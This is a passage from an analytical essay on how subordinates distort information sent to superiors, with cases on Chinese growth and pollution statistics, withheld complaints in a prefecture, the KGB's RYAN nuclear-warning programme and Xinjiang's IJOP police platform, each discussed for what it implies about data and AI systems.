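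Wallace finds that the gap between GDP growth and electricity growth widens in years when a province's leadership changes. The gap can have causes other than false reporting, such as a shift from steelmaking to services, but it is harder to see why these would coincide with leadership changes. A new leader could change what a province produces, though probably not so quickly. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Can you trust Chinese government statistics?* (2014) accepts the argument and adds that Chinese statistics have many other problems, so they are not simply too high.

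Provinces may also falsify growth figures to meet their targets. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, describes a working paper by Zhang and colleagues in which very few provinces report growth just below their target and many report growth just above it. Real effort could produce some of this pattern, because officials who are about to miss a target have a strong reason to push through another project, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that figures were invented. But some leaders have known for years that the figures are unreliable. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, smiled as he called GDP figures "man-made" while he was running Liaoning province.

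In 2017, Liaoning's governor confirmed this suspicion. He admitted that city and county officials had inflated fiscal revenue by at least 20 per cent from 2011 to 2014, and said they did it to advance their careers (Fortune, 2017).

Other confessions followed, and they suggest that officials who once inflated figures may later understate them. In January 2018 the Binhai district of Tianjin cut its reported GDP for 2016 from 1 trillion yuan to 665.4 billion. South China Morning Post's *Why Chinese officials are suddenly coming clean over cooking the books* suggests that Beijing's new emphasis on sustainable growth had made high figures less valuable. Caixin's *Officials Come Clean About Cooking the Books* (2018) mentions another theory, that a local government with weak revenue can make a better case for money from the central government. Nobody has shown that this was the motive. If it was,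 some of the new figures may be too low, and software that had learned to mark down reports from these places would make the error worse.

Researchers have used machine learning to look for false reports. Jiang and Wallace (2017), in *Informal Institutions and Authoritarian Information Systems*, estimate a "plausible growth rate" with a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. They measure falsification by the difference between this rate and the reported one. The method needs other data that officials have not falsified. Electricity figures are useful to Wallace because few superiors look at them. If Beijing started to judge officials by a model that used these figures, officials would have a reason to falsify them too.

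### Complaints that never reached the province

Officials can mislead their superiors without reporting anything false. Leaked emails gave Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, a rare chance to compare what one office knew with what it passed on. The emails, leaked in December 2014, came from the party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south central China that Pan and Chen call "J. Prefecture". A prefecture is the level of government between a province and its counties.

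The department's duties include monitoring online complaints, and its staff wrote regular summaries of posts that had caused public anger. They emailed some summaries to the provincial propaganda department, asking provincial leaders in the subject line to inspect them, and kept the rest within the prefecture. Not counting exact duplicates, the summaries from January to November 2014 contained 1,412 complaints, of which the province received 590.

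Pan and Chen read the complaints and recorded which ones accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, illegal land seizures or violence. They also went through the biographies of the prefecture's 14 top leaders. In six of its twelve county-level units, at least two of these leaders had been born or had worked there.

| Complaint accuses | Complaints | Passed to the province | Share passed on |
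|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| A county with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Any other county | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those about other matters | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

The department protected its own bosses most and their old colleagues somewhat less. It told the province about a police station chief in one county who had allegedly used torture to extract confessions, but it did not pass on a complaint from another county that city management officers were beating people for amusement outside the building where the county was hosting a provincial conference on petitions and social stability.

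The department might have had more innocent reasons for holding complaints back. It might have forwarded only the most important ones, those that came from personal experience, or those that only the province could resolve. After Pan and Chen allowed for these possibilities, and for the chance that the province would hear of an incident in other ways, complaints about the prefecture government were still 21 percentage points less likely to be forwarded than the rest. The result for connected counties is weaker, with a gap of 11 points that is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, a lenient standard.

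More important complaints seem to have been less likely to reach the province. Complaints about problems that affected a group of people were 46 percentage points less likely to reach it than those about problems that affected one person or household. The mildest complaints were also much more likely to reach it than the angriest, but this finding is less reliable because Pan and Chen measured tone with a model trained on film reviews.

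Prefecture propaganda departments leave out complaints because the department head's promotion depends more on the prefecture's leaders than on the provincial propaganda department. Leaving out a complaint is also safer than inventing a number, because a department that sends its summaries on time has done what the rules require, and nobody can point to a false sentence in them.

This kind of distortion is harder for a provincial-level AI system to deal with than Nanning's. Complaints about the prefecture government made up 5.5 per cent of what the department found but 2.9 per cent of what it sent up. Software trained on the summaries would underestimate their share by about half. Checking each reported complaint against the facts wouldn't help, because the reported complaints were as genuine as the ones left out.

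The province could have found the missing complaints online. The prefecture could delete posts only on websites it ran, which carried 16 per cent of the complaints, and most of the others remained public. The department withheld them anyway, which suggests that it didn't expect the province to look. Central authorities have more resources, and Pan and Chen cite research on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, which found that posts naming officials and mentioning corruption predicted later corruption charges. Software that reads citizens' posts could therefore bypass an office like this one, as long as citizens still dare to write them.

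Pan and Chen studied one prefecture for less than a year. They can't prove the emails are genuine, though the size and complexity of the archive make forgery unlikely, and they don't know what officials told the province by phone. J. Prefecture doesn't seem unusual. Pan and Chen think its leaders had more to gain from promotion than their provincial superiors did, and they found the same arrangement in 45 of 54 other randomly chosen prefectures.

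### A machine in place of the reporter

Air pollution is a better test of what an independent channel can do, because a machine can measure it. Chinese cities used to supply their own pollution figures. Automatic monitors took over under a programme that the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) dates to 2014.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used the switch to automatic monitors to estimate how much pollution the cities had been hiding. In a regression discontinuity design, they compared reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and just after the day each city's monitoring became automatic. Pollution varies with the weather and the season, but starting a new monitor doesn't change it, so a jump in the reported figures on that day comes from the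 reporting. Cities switched on different days, so one nationwide spell of smog can't explain the result. The study contains 654 comparisons of this kind.

Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent as soon as monitoring became automatic, and it stayed higher. A city that had been reporting 100 micrograms per cubic metre would typically report 135 with the new monitors. If the monitors were right, the old reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution.

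Greenstone and colleagues also found that underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in cities where the air was actually dirtier. New instruments that simply read higher than the old ones by a uniform margin would not produce this pattern. Poor cities may have had worse equipment and less training, so incompetence could account for part of the gap, but it is less clear why incompetence would so regularly make the air look cleaner. Deliberate misreporting fits the pattern better, because officials in dirty cities had more to hide.

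The misreporting also misled residents. When monitoring became automatic, online searches for face masks and air filters increased, and such searches predict purchases well. People had apparently bought too little protection because they believed the old figures. The automatic monitors gave the centre better information and also benefited the population, which not every independent channel does.

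The 35 per cent is close to the padding factor in the harvest example, but that factor was the same everywhere, while this one varied from city to city. Adding 35 per cent to each old figure would therefore not have repaired the data. Software that used those data to decide where to fund cleaner heating would have tended to pass over the poor, dirty cities that needed it most. More years of the same reports would not have corrected this, for the reasons given in the harvest example.

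A model trained on data from the whole period can draw false conclusions from the switch. Recorded pollution rose sharply in hundreds of places and stayed high. If a city closed a coal plant in the week its monitoring became automatic, a model without that date would learn that closing coal plants makes the air worse. Good data from after the switch don't fix the earlier records, so developers have to know when each place switched.

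### Spraying the monitors

After automation, officials no longer directly controlled the figures sent to Beijing, but they could still tamper with the monitoring stations in their cities. In June 2015 officials in the northern city of Hanzhong sprayed water onto monitoring equipment, according to Saigoneer's *China Punishes Environmental Officials for Falsifying Air Quality Data*, which relies on a Telegraph report. In 2016 the authorities caught the head of a monitoring station in Xi'an and his staff falsifying its data. Their performance evaluations depended on the readings, and they wanted to avoid penalties for failing to reduce pollution.

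Other cities used mist cannons, which are usually mounted on trucks and spray a fine mist to bring down airborne particles over a small area. Many cities, including Beijing, use them legitimately. In September and October 2017, officials in Xinyu, Jiangxi province, used them around a monitoring station. Zheng (2018) quotes the environment ministry's explanation that local leaders "felt great pressure about the air quality assessment". The Japan Times (2018) reported that officials in Xinyang, Henan province, had also sprayed water on sensors. Caixin (2018) reported that the city government of Shaoyang, Hunan province, sent two trucks to spray near two stations during smog in late November.

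The best-known case came to light because water froze on the environmental protection bureau's building in Shizuishan, in the Ningxia region. From 2 to 5 December, a mist cannon sprayed the air around the national monitoring station on the building's roof, and the water ran down the walls. China Daily's *Frozen water offers evidence of deception* reports that pictures of the ice-covered building spread online and that two officials were punished.

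In March 2018 the ministry announced that it had punished officials for spraying nine stations in seven cities. *Air quality data faked; officials punished* (Hou, 2018) reports that some lost their posts or were demoted, while others received warnings.

When a mist cannon sprays near a monitor, the monitor still accurately measures the air that reaches it, but that air is no longer typical of the city. Inspectors would find no fault in the instrument or its connection to Beijing. In the terms of the formal models, the observed reward is correct for the air at the sensor, but the designers wrongly assume that it represents the air people breathe.

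Even so, tampering with monitors is much harder than changing a written figure, which an official can do alone at his desk. To spray a station, he needs a truck, a crew and a lot of water, he has to keep spraying for as long as the smog lasts, and passers-by can photograph it. Software can also help by flagging stations for inspection when their readings suddenly fall far below those of their neighbours. The known cases can't show how common tampering is, because the authorities publicise only what they catch. But if it had been widespread and effective, the 35 per cent jump would have faded, and Greenstone and colleagues found that it lasted.

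### Where the fraud went

Much of the fraud that worries Beijing in 2026 involves checks on what factories and other businesses release, rather than measurements of city air. China relies partly on commercial laboratories for these checks. *新华视点丨起底部分社会化环境监测机构数据造假套路* (金, 水 and colleagues, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes how authorities in Anhui province caught private monitoring firms issuing false reports for profit. The firms' motive differs from that of local officials, who fear their superiors, and similar frauds could occur in any country where the business under inspection chooses and pays the inspector.

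At a meeting in September 2026, the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem. According to a state television report on the meeting, carried in 每经网's *分三阶段整治！多部门联合部署深入打击生态环境监测机构弄虚作假* (2026), higher levels of government have taken over responsibility for monitoring environmental quality in recent years. That change removed local officials from those measurements, but commercial agencies still take others. Nobody has published a comparison of how much these agencies falsified before and after automation, so it would be wrong to conclude that automation caused their fraud.

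A new environmental code that came into force on 15 August 2026 bans people from interfering with sampling, swapping samples, altering monitoring conditions and fabricating records, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The ban on altering monitoring conditions seems to cover mist cannons. In the first stage of the minister's campaign against fraud, the agencies must inspect themselves and list their own problems. The organisers evidently don't expect complete honesty, because they also plan spot checks for concealed problems and for "sham rectification", in which an agency only pretends to fix a problem.

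The ministry now also uses satellites and AI to look for pollution. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site checks fell by nearly 40 per cent in 2025, while inspectors found problems at a higher rate. Officials credit the new technology. Satellites are a more independent channel than rooftop monitors because local officials can't get near them to distort the readings.

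The higher rate suggests that the software picks better targets than inspectors did before, but it doesn't measure how many polluters the software misses. With 40 per cent fewer checks, the rate also has to rise by two thirds to keep the total number of discoveries the same. If inspectors mostly visit sites that the software has flagged, their findings will later become training data that leaves out the other sites. Later versions could then keep missing a type of pollution that the software misses today, even if every inspector is honest. Random visits to unflagged sites would guard against this, but a ministry that wants a better hit rate is tempted to cut them.

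### Facts that depend on judgement

Air is easier to monitor than revenue because particles are there whether or not anyone reports them, while revenue exists only through what officials do and how they classify it. A direct link from Nanning's bank accounts to Beijing would have transmitted each land fee accurately, but to recognise the fraud, somebody would still have had to ask what the companies received in exchange and whether the compensation was for a real loss. Automation can help with part of this, for example by tracing money that returns to its starting point. It can't decide whether a landscaping project is really flood control, or protect records from people who have permission to delete them.

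The centre also chooses what to measure. ThinkND's *Jeremy Wallace Lecture “Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts”* summarises the argument of Wallace's later book, *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, that China's leaders after Mao relied on a "limited, quantified vision" of the country and problems built up in the areas it missed. Thornton's review of the book, also titled *Seeking Truth and Hiding Facts*, recounts that Xi Jinping warned in 2013 against treating officials as heroes for GDP growth alone. Judging officials that way is a specification failure, and reliable sensors could make it worse. When one figure becomes hard to fake and still counts towards promotion, officials have reason to focus on it and neglect whatever the centre doesn't measure.

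Many of the complaints in J. Prefecture were about questions of this kind, such as whether a village had really agreed to give up its land or whether a prisoner had confessed freely. A camera might have recorded the officers beating people outside the conference on social stability. But if the footage had gone to the prefecture first, the same officials who withheld the complaint would have decided whether to send it to the province.

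## The KGB's RYAN programme for predicting nuclear attack

Soviet leaders feared that the United States and its NATO allies might launch a surprise nuclear attack, and they ordered the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, to watch for preparations. In the early 1980s KGB officers sent Moscow bad news that they didn't believe, whereas the propaganda officials in J. Prefecture kept bad news from their superiors.

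Soviet military leaders remembered Germany's surprise attack in 1941. By 1981 relations with Washington had worsened over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and NATO planned to station new Pershing II missiles in West Germany from late 1983. Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the country, believed these could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles from America. In two secret speeches in 1981, he told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group in Washington, published the speeches from Ukrainian KGB files.

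The resulting programme was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, with a V for "surprise". Both names cover two separate activities, a computer model that scored the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States and an order to KGB officers abroad to report signs of an attack. Much of what we know about both activities comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board in the United States. The National Security Archive (2015) obtained its release after a twelve-year fight, though with many passages blacked out.

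### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s to track what Soviet officials called the "correlation of forces", meaning the overall military, economic and political balance. According to the Board, military and economic specialists built a database of 40,000 weighted elements, based on the factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The State Planning Committee supplied classified figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

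The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | American power |
| 70 | Soviet Union has a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Soviet Union is safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | Actual Soviet score in 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union is dangerously inferior |

The Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, is said to have received monthly reports based on the model. The reports were unflattering. Some in the KGB had expected technological progress to improve the Soviet position, but the score got worse.

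The score measured Soviet strength relative to American strength, and KGB analysts linked it to war by assuming that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. A fall from 60 to 45 could mean that American power had grown by a third while Soviet power stood still, or that Soviet power had shrunk by a quarter while American power stayed the same. Neither would require anyone in Washington to plan a war. The Politburo wanted to know whether an attack was coming, but the model calculated how far the Soviet Union had fallen behind. Accurate data would not have fixed this specification failure. The analysts also could not test the thresholds of 40 and 60, because no nuclear power had ever launched a nuclear strike on another. For the same reason, software that learns from past cases would have had no examples to train on.

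The Board didn't know what the individual elements were, so it couldn't explain how the model produced a score of 45. It also couldn't tell how much the scores influenced the Politburo. The declassified text includes a claim, with its source redacted, that the Soviet Union would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40. But the Board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had made any plans based on the scores. It suspected that a number appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers, which is plausible but only a guess.

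Records from other communist states complicate this account. The historian Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, describes RYAN as a long research project, still far from finished in 1983, on using computers to analyse intelligence. East German officials doubted that the Soviets could make it work. This may have been a different system from the one that produced the monthly scores, or the Board's sources may have overstated how advanced the system was.

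### What officers had to look for

In 1981 Andropov set up a special institute inside the KGB to work out what officers abroad should report. Its staff asked for more time, but he wanted the first instructions ready by November. Some officers in the field told the Board's sources that the rush had produced badly thought-out requirements.

The most detailed early instructions to become public date from February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, published them in 1991 with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow sent them to the heads of KGB stations in Western countries, Japan and some developing countries, addressing each by name, and set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. According to the National Security Archive's summary, officers had to find out where government leaders would take shelter in a war, watch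 the places where NATO kept its missiles, check the stocks in blood banks, and follow the activities of church leaders. Officers had to report on some of these matters at least every two weeks.

The list of warning signs grew, and a KGB catalogue from November 1984, which Miles describes, includes unusually full car parks at the White House and elsewhere, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, museums closing to evacuate their collections, and the mass slaughter of livestock. Other instructions told officers to monitor the movement of gold, jewellery and rare paintings.

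Some of the signs the KGB watched for made sense. Activity at missile depots and in military communications might well have changed before an attack, and the KGB's watchers did identify the aircraft from which an American president would govern during a nuclear war. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, a collection of East German records with commentary, Nate Jones finds the full catalogue of signs more rational than the shorter list that Gordievsky published. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, is less impressed. He thinks the KGB based the signs partly on how its own side would prepare for war, and possibly on lessons from the German invasion of 1941. About a third of America's strategic nuclear forces were on permanent alert, so they could have attacked without preparations such as slaughtering cattle.

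The catalogue contained 292 indicators. In 1986 the East German foreign intelligence service reported that it could cover 226 of them, "albeit in varying degrees". Fischer found no weights or ranking for the indicators, and no set number of them that would have counted as a warning. The 40,000 weights belonged to the balance-of-power model.

Without such a rule, false positives are a serious problem. Suppose each of the 292 signs has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any given fortnight for some innocent reason, such as a blood drive after a train crash. An officer watching for all of them would see about three every fortnight, even in peacetime. If the signs occurred independently, only about one fortnight in nineteen would have none. The East German records mention the danger of false conclusions, but Fischer found no evidence that anyone solved the problem.

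### Alarming reports from officers who had doubts

According to the Board, none of the political officers who worked on RYAN at the London station believed that an attack was imminent. Two of them told the station chief that Moscow was wrong to think the United States was preparing to start a war. They also thought the station was partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

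The reports continued, and by 1984 some of them were based on very little evidence. In March the station chief told the officer in charge of RYAN to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The station had learned of it from a British newspaper, but the cable reached Moscow with top priority and the label "of strategic importance". That month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report about cruise missiles. KGB stations usually left out their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could easily have mistaken a newspaper story for secret intelligence.

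The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on the list, and Moscow singled out the report for praise. Headquarters shared its own interpretations to encourage the station. When it obtained a NATO document that called for better communications in a crisis, it described this as a further significant sign of preparations for a surprise attack, although better communications can also prevent an unwanted war.

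Leaders were worried, so they demanded reports. Officers searched for anything that matched the list of warning signs and sent it without context. Headquarters took the reports as support for its fears and asked for more. The Board calls this a "self-reinforcing cycle", and Gordievsky, quoted by Schaefer and colleagues, called it "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". He said that officers at the stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it.

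Suppose, using invented figures, that Moscow starts by giving a 10 per cent chance that NATO is preparing an attack. A certain kind of sign turns up 90 per cent of the time if NATO is preparing one and 30 per cent if it isn't. One such sign raises the chance to 25 per cent, and three independent ones raise it to 75 per cent. But if officers always find something to report, whatever NATO does, their reports carry no information and the chance should stay at 10 per cent. A headquarters that doesn't know how its officers choose what to report will keep raising its estimate anyway. A computer would do the same if its programmers assumed that the reports were a fair sample.

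The details from London call for some caution. The Board names Gordievsky, who worked in London, as one of its sources, so much of the detail probably came from him. The most vivid examples also date from March 1984, several months after the supposed peak of the danger. But other evidence supports the general outline. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran the KGB's foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that some officers abroad had to report on RYAN tasks every two weeks.

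### A question that invited one answer

Moscow's instructions to officers were to uncover preparations for an attack. They didn't include assessing NATO's overall intentions or looking for evidence that it had no such plans. Moscow did require officers to report even when they had found nothing, which the Board says was a first for KGB stations. Such a report would have recorded that one station had seen no signs of preparations in two weeks, which is weaker than positive evidence of peaceful intentions.

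The KGB and the East Germans had evidence of that stronger kind. They had agents at NATO headquarters and knew its alert procedures in detail. NATO designed those procedures to warn of a Soviet-bloc attack, but Fischer explains that the two services decided NATO could also use them to launch an attack of its own. Once analysts count defensive measures as possible preparations for attack, hardly anything an opponent does can reassure them. A police system in Xinjiang, described below, goes further and treats missing evidence as a reason for suspicion.

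This specification failure made a feedback failure more likely, because the report had no obvious place for an officer's doubts. It is harder to establish how dangerous it was to voice them. The Board says that many senior KGB specialists on America had serious reservations about some of Andropov's views. It also suspects that civilian foreign-policy experts adopted a gloomier tone in early 1983 because they realised they were out of step with officials. Wolf later called RYAN a "burdensome waste of time", yet his service built an elaborate warning system of its own. But the Board's account of London describes praise, requirements and reminders rather than punishments. The station often failed to send its fortnightly report, and Moscow asked for it again.

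Fear of punishment may therefore have mattered less than the rewards for agreeing. The dictator's dilemma is usually illustrated with subjects who flatter their ruler, but subjects can also please a ruler by confirming fears he has announced. Andropov had declared the threat before the reports began to arrive, so the people writing them could easily repeat his assumption.

Officials did express some criticism in technical language, since it was safer to say that the indicators needed work than that the threat didn't exist. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed to be more precise and spoke of "the problem of not getting deceived". Wolf added a note that analysts had to keep checking whether a development really was a crisis.

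### Did the reports bring war closer in 1983?

From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer 83, in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Gordievsky said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases. He took the telegram to mean that Moscow thought the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

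The Board considered the danger real. It listed unusual military measures in the Soviet bloc around the time of the exercise, such as moving nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them and suspending all flights from 4 to 10 November except intelligence missions. It had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviets, though it found the depth of their concern "difficult to gauge". American intelligence agencies had detected no large-scale preparations for war, but the Board questioned whether the agencies would have noticed them.

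The National Security Archive adds evidence from the Soviet side. Eight days after the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, wrote in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were getting harder to distinguish from real deployments for an attack. The Soviet general staff's journal repeated the warning in February 1984. Because the journal was confidential, the warning there is less likely to have been propaganda. Even so, the Archive concedes that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch.

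Miles argues that Soviet leaders never thought Able Archer was cover for an attack. East German military intelligence knew the script in advance and wrote that it didn't reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. A Czechoslovak report gave the exercise little more than a page. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters. Miles also says the military alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its simulated nuclear strikes, when a real attack would have been most likely. The Board puts the end of the alert at about 11 November.

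The Soviets also had sources independent of the RYAN officers who looked for signs such as full car parks. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war. According to an officer of the Soviet general staff, the military listened to the communications system that NATO would use to release nuclear weapons and expected to recognise a real order. These sources could show that nothing was happening, which RYAN's list was poorly suited to do.

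Miles also cites an incident on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, and the general staff accepted his judgement immediately. Miles argues that commanders would have been slower to dismiss the warning if they had been expecting an attack. This is only one case, but it shows that an officer could contradict a computer's warning and be believed.

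Miles's case also has gaps. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and calm in East Germany doesn't prove that Moscow was calm. Andropov was seriously ill and governed from his sickbed, so important conversations may be missing from the Politburo minutes, although Miles cites Andropov's security detail, who said there were no emergency visits. Former officials also had reason to play down how frightened they had been. Viktor Yesin, a senior officer in the Soviet missile forces, gave testimony that supports both sides. He said that his forces went on combat alert during the exercise, but also that they knew NATO wasn't really preparing a strike, even if they couldn't rule one out completely.

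RYAN was already active in October 1983, though Miles argues persuasively that it was unfinished. In talks that month, Kryuchkov told Wolf that officers abroad were sending fortnightly reports but that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be taken, so Moscow was collecting signs of war before it had worked out how to interpret them.

The documents show that Andropov made warning of a nuclear attack a top priority in 1981, that officers were reporting on it by 1983, and that parts of the Soviet armed forces raised their readiness that November. They don't show that RYAN reports caused the alert or that anyone in the Politburo considered striking first. Jones had no RYAN reports from November 1983 to work from, and Miles says that Gordievsky's telegram has not turned up in any archive. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024), which also uses the East German records,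 concludes that the theory that RYAN played a central part in a November crisis is "probably wrong". The evidence for a cycle of false confirmation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this cycle nearly started a war.

In May 1984, American analysts told the president they strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board complained that the analysts had explained away facts that didn't fit. Miles thinks their conclusion was right, but the Board's proposed remedy doesn't depend on that. The Board wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation, estimate how likely it was, and say how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. If the KGB had asked its officers to do this, they would have had to consider whether a blood-donor campaign was a preparation for war or just a sign that hospitals needed blood.

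### Reports without a threat

In London, the sense of urgency faded during 1984. The Board recounts that when the acting station chief raised RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow in January 1985, the colleague replied with a Russian expletive.

The bureaucracy still kept growing. Schaefer and colleagues report that in July 1984 the KGB created a new RYAN division with 300 posts. It had trouble finding qualified people and had filled only 50 of the posts when Shapkin briefed the East Germans. East Germany began systematic reporting in 1985, just before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and relations with Washington started to improve.

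Monthly summaries continued until at least April 1989. One from September 1987, whose title referred to indicators of a sudden nuclear missile attack, noted that NATO was eliminating some of its nuclear missiles. The KGB closed the programme in late 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved. Vadim Bakatin, the KGB's last chairman, said that RYAN had been reduced to regular reports that one country or another did not intend to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

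## The police platform that flags people in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region in the far north-west of China, have also used a long list of warning signs, but theirs concern individual people. A computer system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) flags these people. A resident can come under suspicion for giving up her smartphone or seldom using her front door, and the answers an officer enters in an app can help send her to a detention camp.

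Most of China's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, live in Xinjiang. In 2009 riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed nearly 200 people, most of them from China's Han majority, and attacks by Uyghurs killed dozens more from 2013 on. The Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that after the riots, officials decided that the police had missed the danger signs because they couldn't identify the people they considered extremists. Officials began to merge records from banks, railways and phone companies. After a bombing at Urumqi's railway station in 2014, they concluded that they still weren't watching Uyghurs closely enough, according to Nureli Abliz, an engineer who worked for the regional government.

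Mass detentions began in late 2016, and credible estimates put the number of people in the camps at up to a million. Human Rights Watch (2018) first described the IJOP publicly, using procurement notices the police had posted since August 2016. The platform receives data from cameras, some with facial recognition, from checkpoints, and from "wifi sniffers" that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also receives records of parcel deliveries, electricity use and visits to petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Officials collect other details in person, such as a resident's blood type and car colour.

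Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) provides the closest look at how police use this information. The organisation obtained the mobile app officers use to communicate with the platform and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The analysts read the app's source code and rebuilt many of its screens, but they had no password and never connected to the platform's servers. So they could see the instructions officers received through the app, but the central system remained "largely a black box".

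### Investigative missions

Officers use the app to record personal data, report anything they find suspicious, and carry out "investigative missions" that the central system sends them. If someone uses more electricity than the platform treats as normal, an officer receives an alert with the dates and meter readings. The officer has to find out the reason and choose it from a menu, which includes new appliances, renovation, farming, owning cutting or welding tools with no reasonable domestic use, and having no explanation. The officer then marks whether the police should investigate in depth, and why.

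Other missions concern people who have stayed abroad "for too long", drivers who fill up a car registered to someone else, and relatives of people who have a new phone number. The platform also sends officers to look for phones, vehicles and identity cards that have gone "off-grid", meaning it can no longer track them. The listed explanations for an off-grid identity card include criminal detention and "political education", an official term for what happens in the camps, so an officer could be sent to look for someone the state had locked up.

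When officers collect data in the street or in the camps, they also have to say whether the person belongs to one of 36 "person types" that call for special attention. These are some of them:

| Subject | Examples of person types |
|---|---|
| Religion | Went on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission; collected money or materials for mosques "with enthusiasm" |
| Links abroad | Returned from abroad; has links to people abroad |
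| Daily life | Doesn't socialise with neighbours and seldom uses the front door; has stopped using a smartphone; uses an abnormal amount of electricity |
| Skills | Knows welding and how to make explosives |
| Official records | Meter number is missing from the data that officials collected on a home visit |
| Earlier treatment | Has undergone political education |

A missing meter number is an odd reason to flag someone, because the official who made the visit may have forgotten to write it down. The last type is more serious because one error can lead to another. If the police send someone to a camp by mistake, her stay there becomes a reason to watch her afterwards.

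Much of the platform appeared to run on simple if-then rules. If the driver of a car isn't its registered owner, for example, the platform orders an investigation. Human Rights Watch couldn't tell how far the central system used more advanced methods. In December 2019, Yuan Yang of the Financial Times reported that AI helped to put data into the platform, for instance through facial recognition, but that there was no evidence it did more. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese military and intelligence documents, instead described the IJOP as a machine-learning platform that substitutes for human judgement. The app supports the more modest description, although there could be a more sophisticated system behind it.

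After the platform flagged residents, Kang reports, administrators questioned them, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. Such scores in Xinjiang often started at 100 points, with deductions for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or just being Uyghur. Kang's account is based partly on leaked software from Landasoft, a Chinese company. The procurement notices list a different supplier, a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC, so the two companies may have built different parts of the system.

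The app also monitors the officers. A screen called "my score" rates an official's progress on IJOP tasks, and another lets his superiors follow it. A mission counts as finished whether the officer finds out what happened or just picks a plausible answer from the menu, which is faster. If Goodhart's law holds here, officers will finish more missions but give less reliable answers. One official complained that his colleagues had worked so hard for the platform that their eyes were red. Officials could also be detained if they got a reputation for disloyalty.

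### One week in June 2017

The numbers come from the China Cables, leaked documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published in November 2019. The documents include four secret bulletins about the IJOP that Xinjiang's party leadership sent to local security officials in June 2017. Mulvenon examined the papers and found that they matched every template for classified Chinese documents he had seen. The Chinese embassy in London called the papers "pure fabrication".

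The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June. In that week the platform sent local governments the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials reported these outcomes:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
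| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

The last row of the table isn't in the bulletin. The four outcomes add up to only 23,993, which leaves 419 people unexplained. The numbers flagged in each prefecture add up to 24,612, which doesn't match the total either. These discrepancies are small and may be copying or translation errors, but they occur in a document that gives exact counts.

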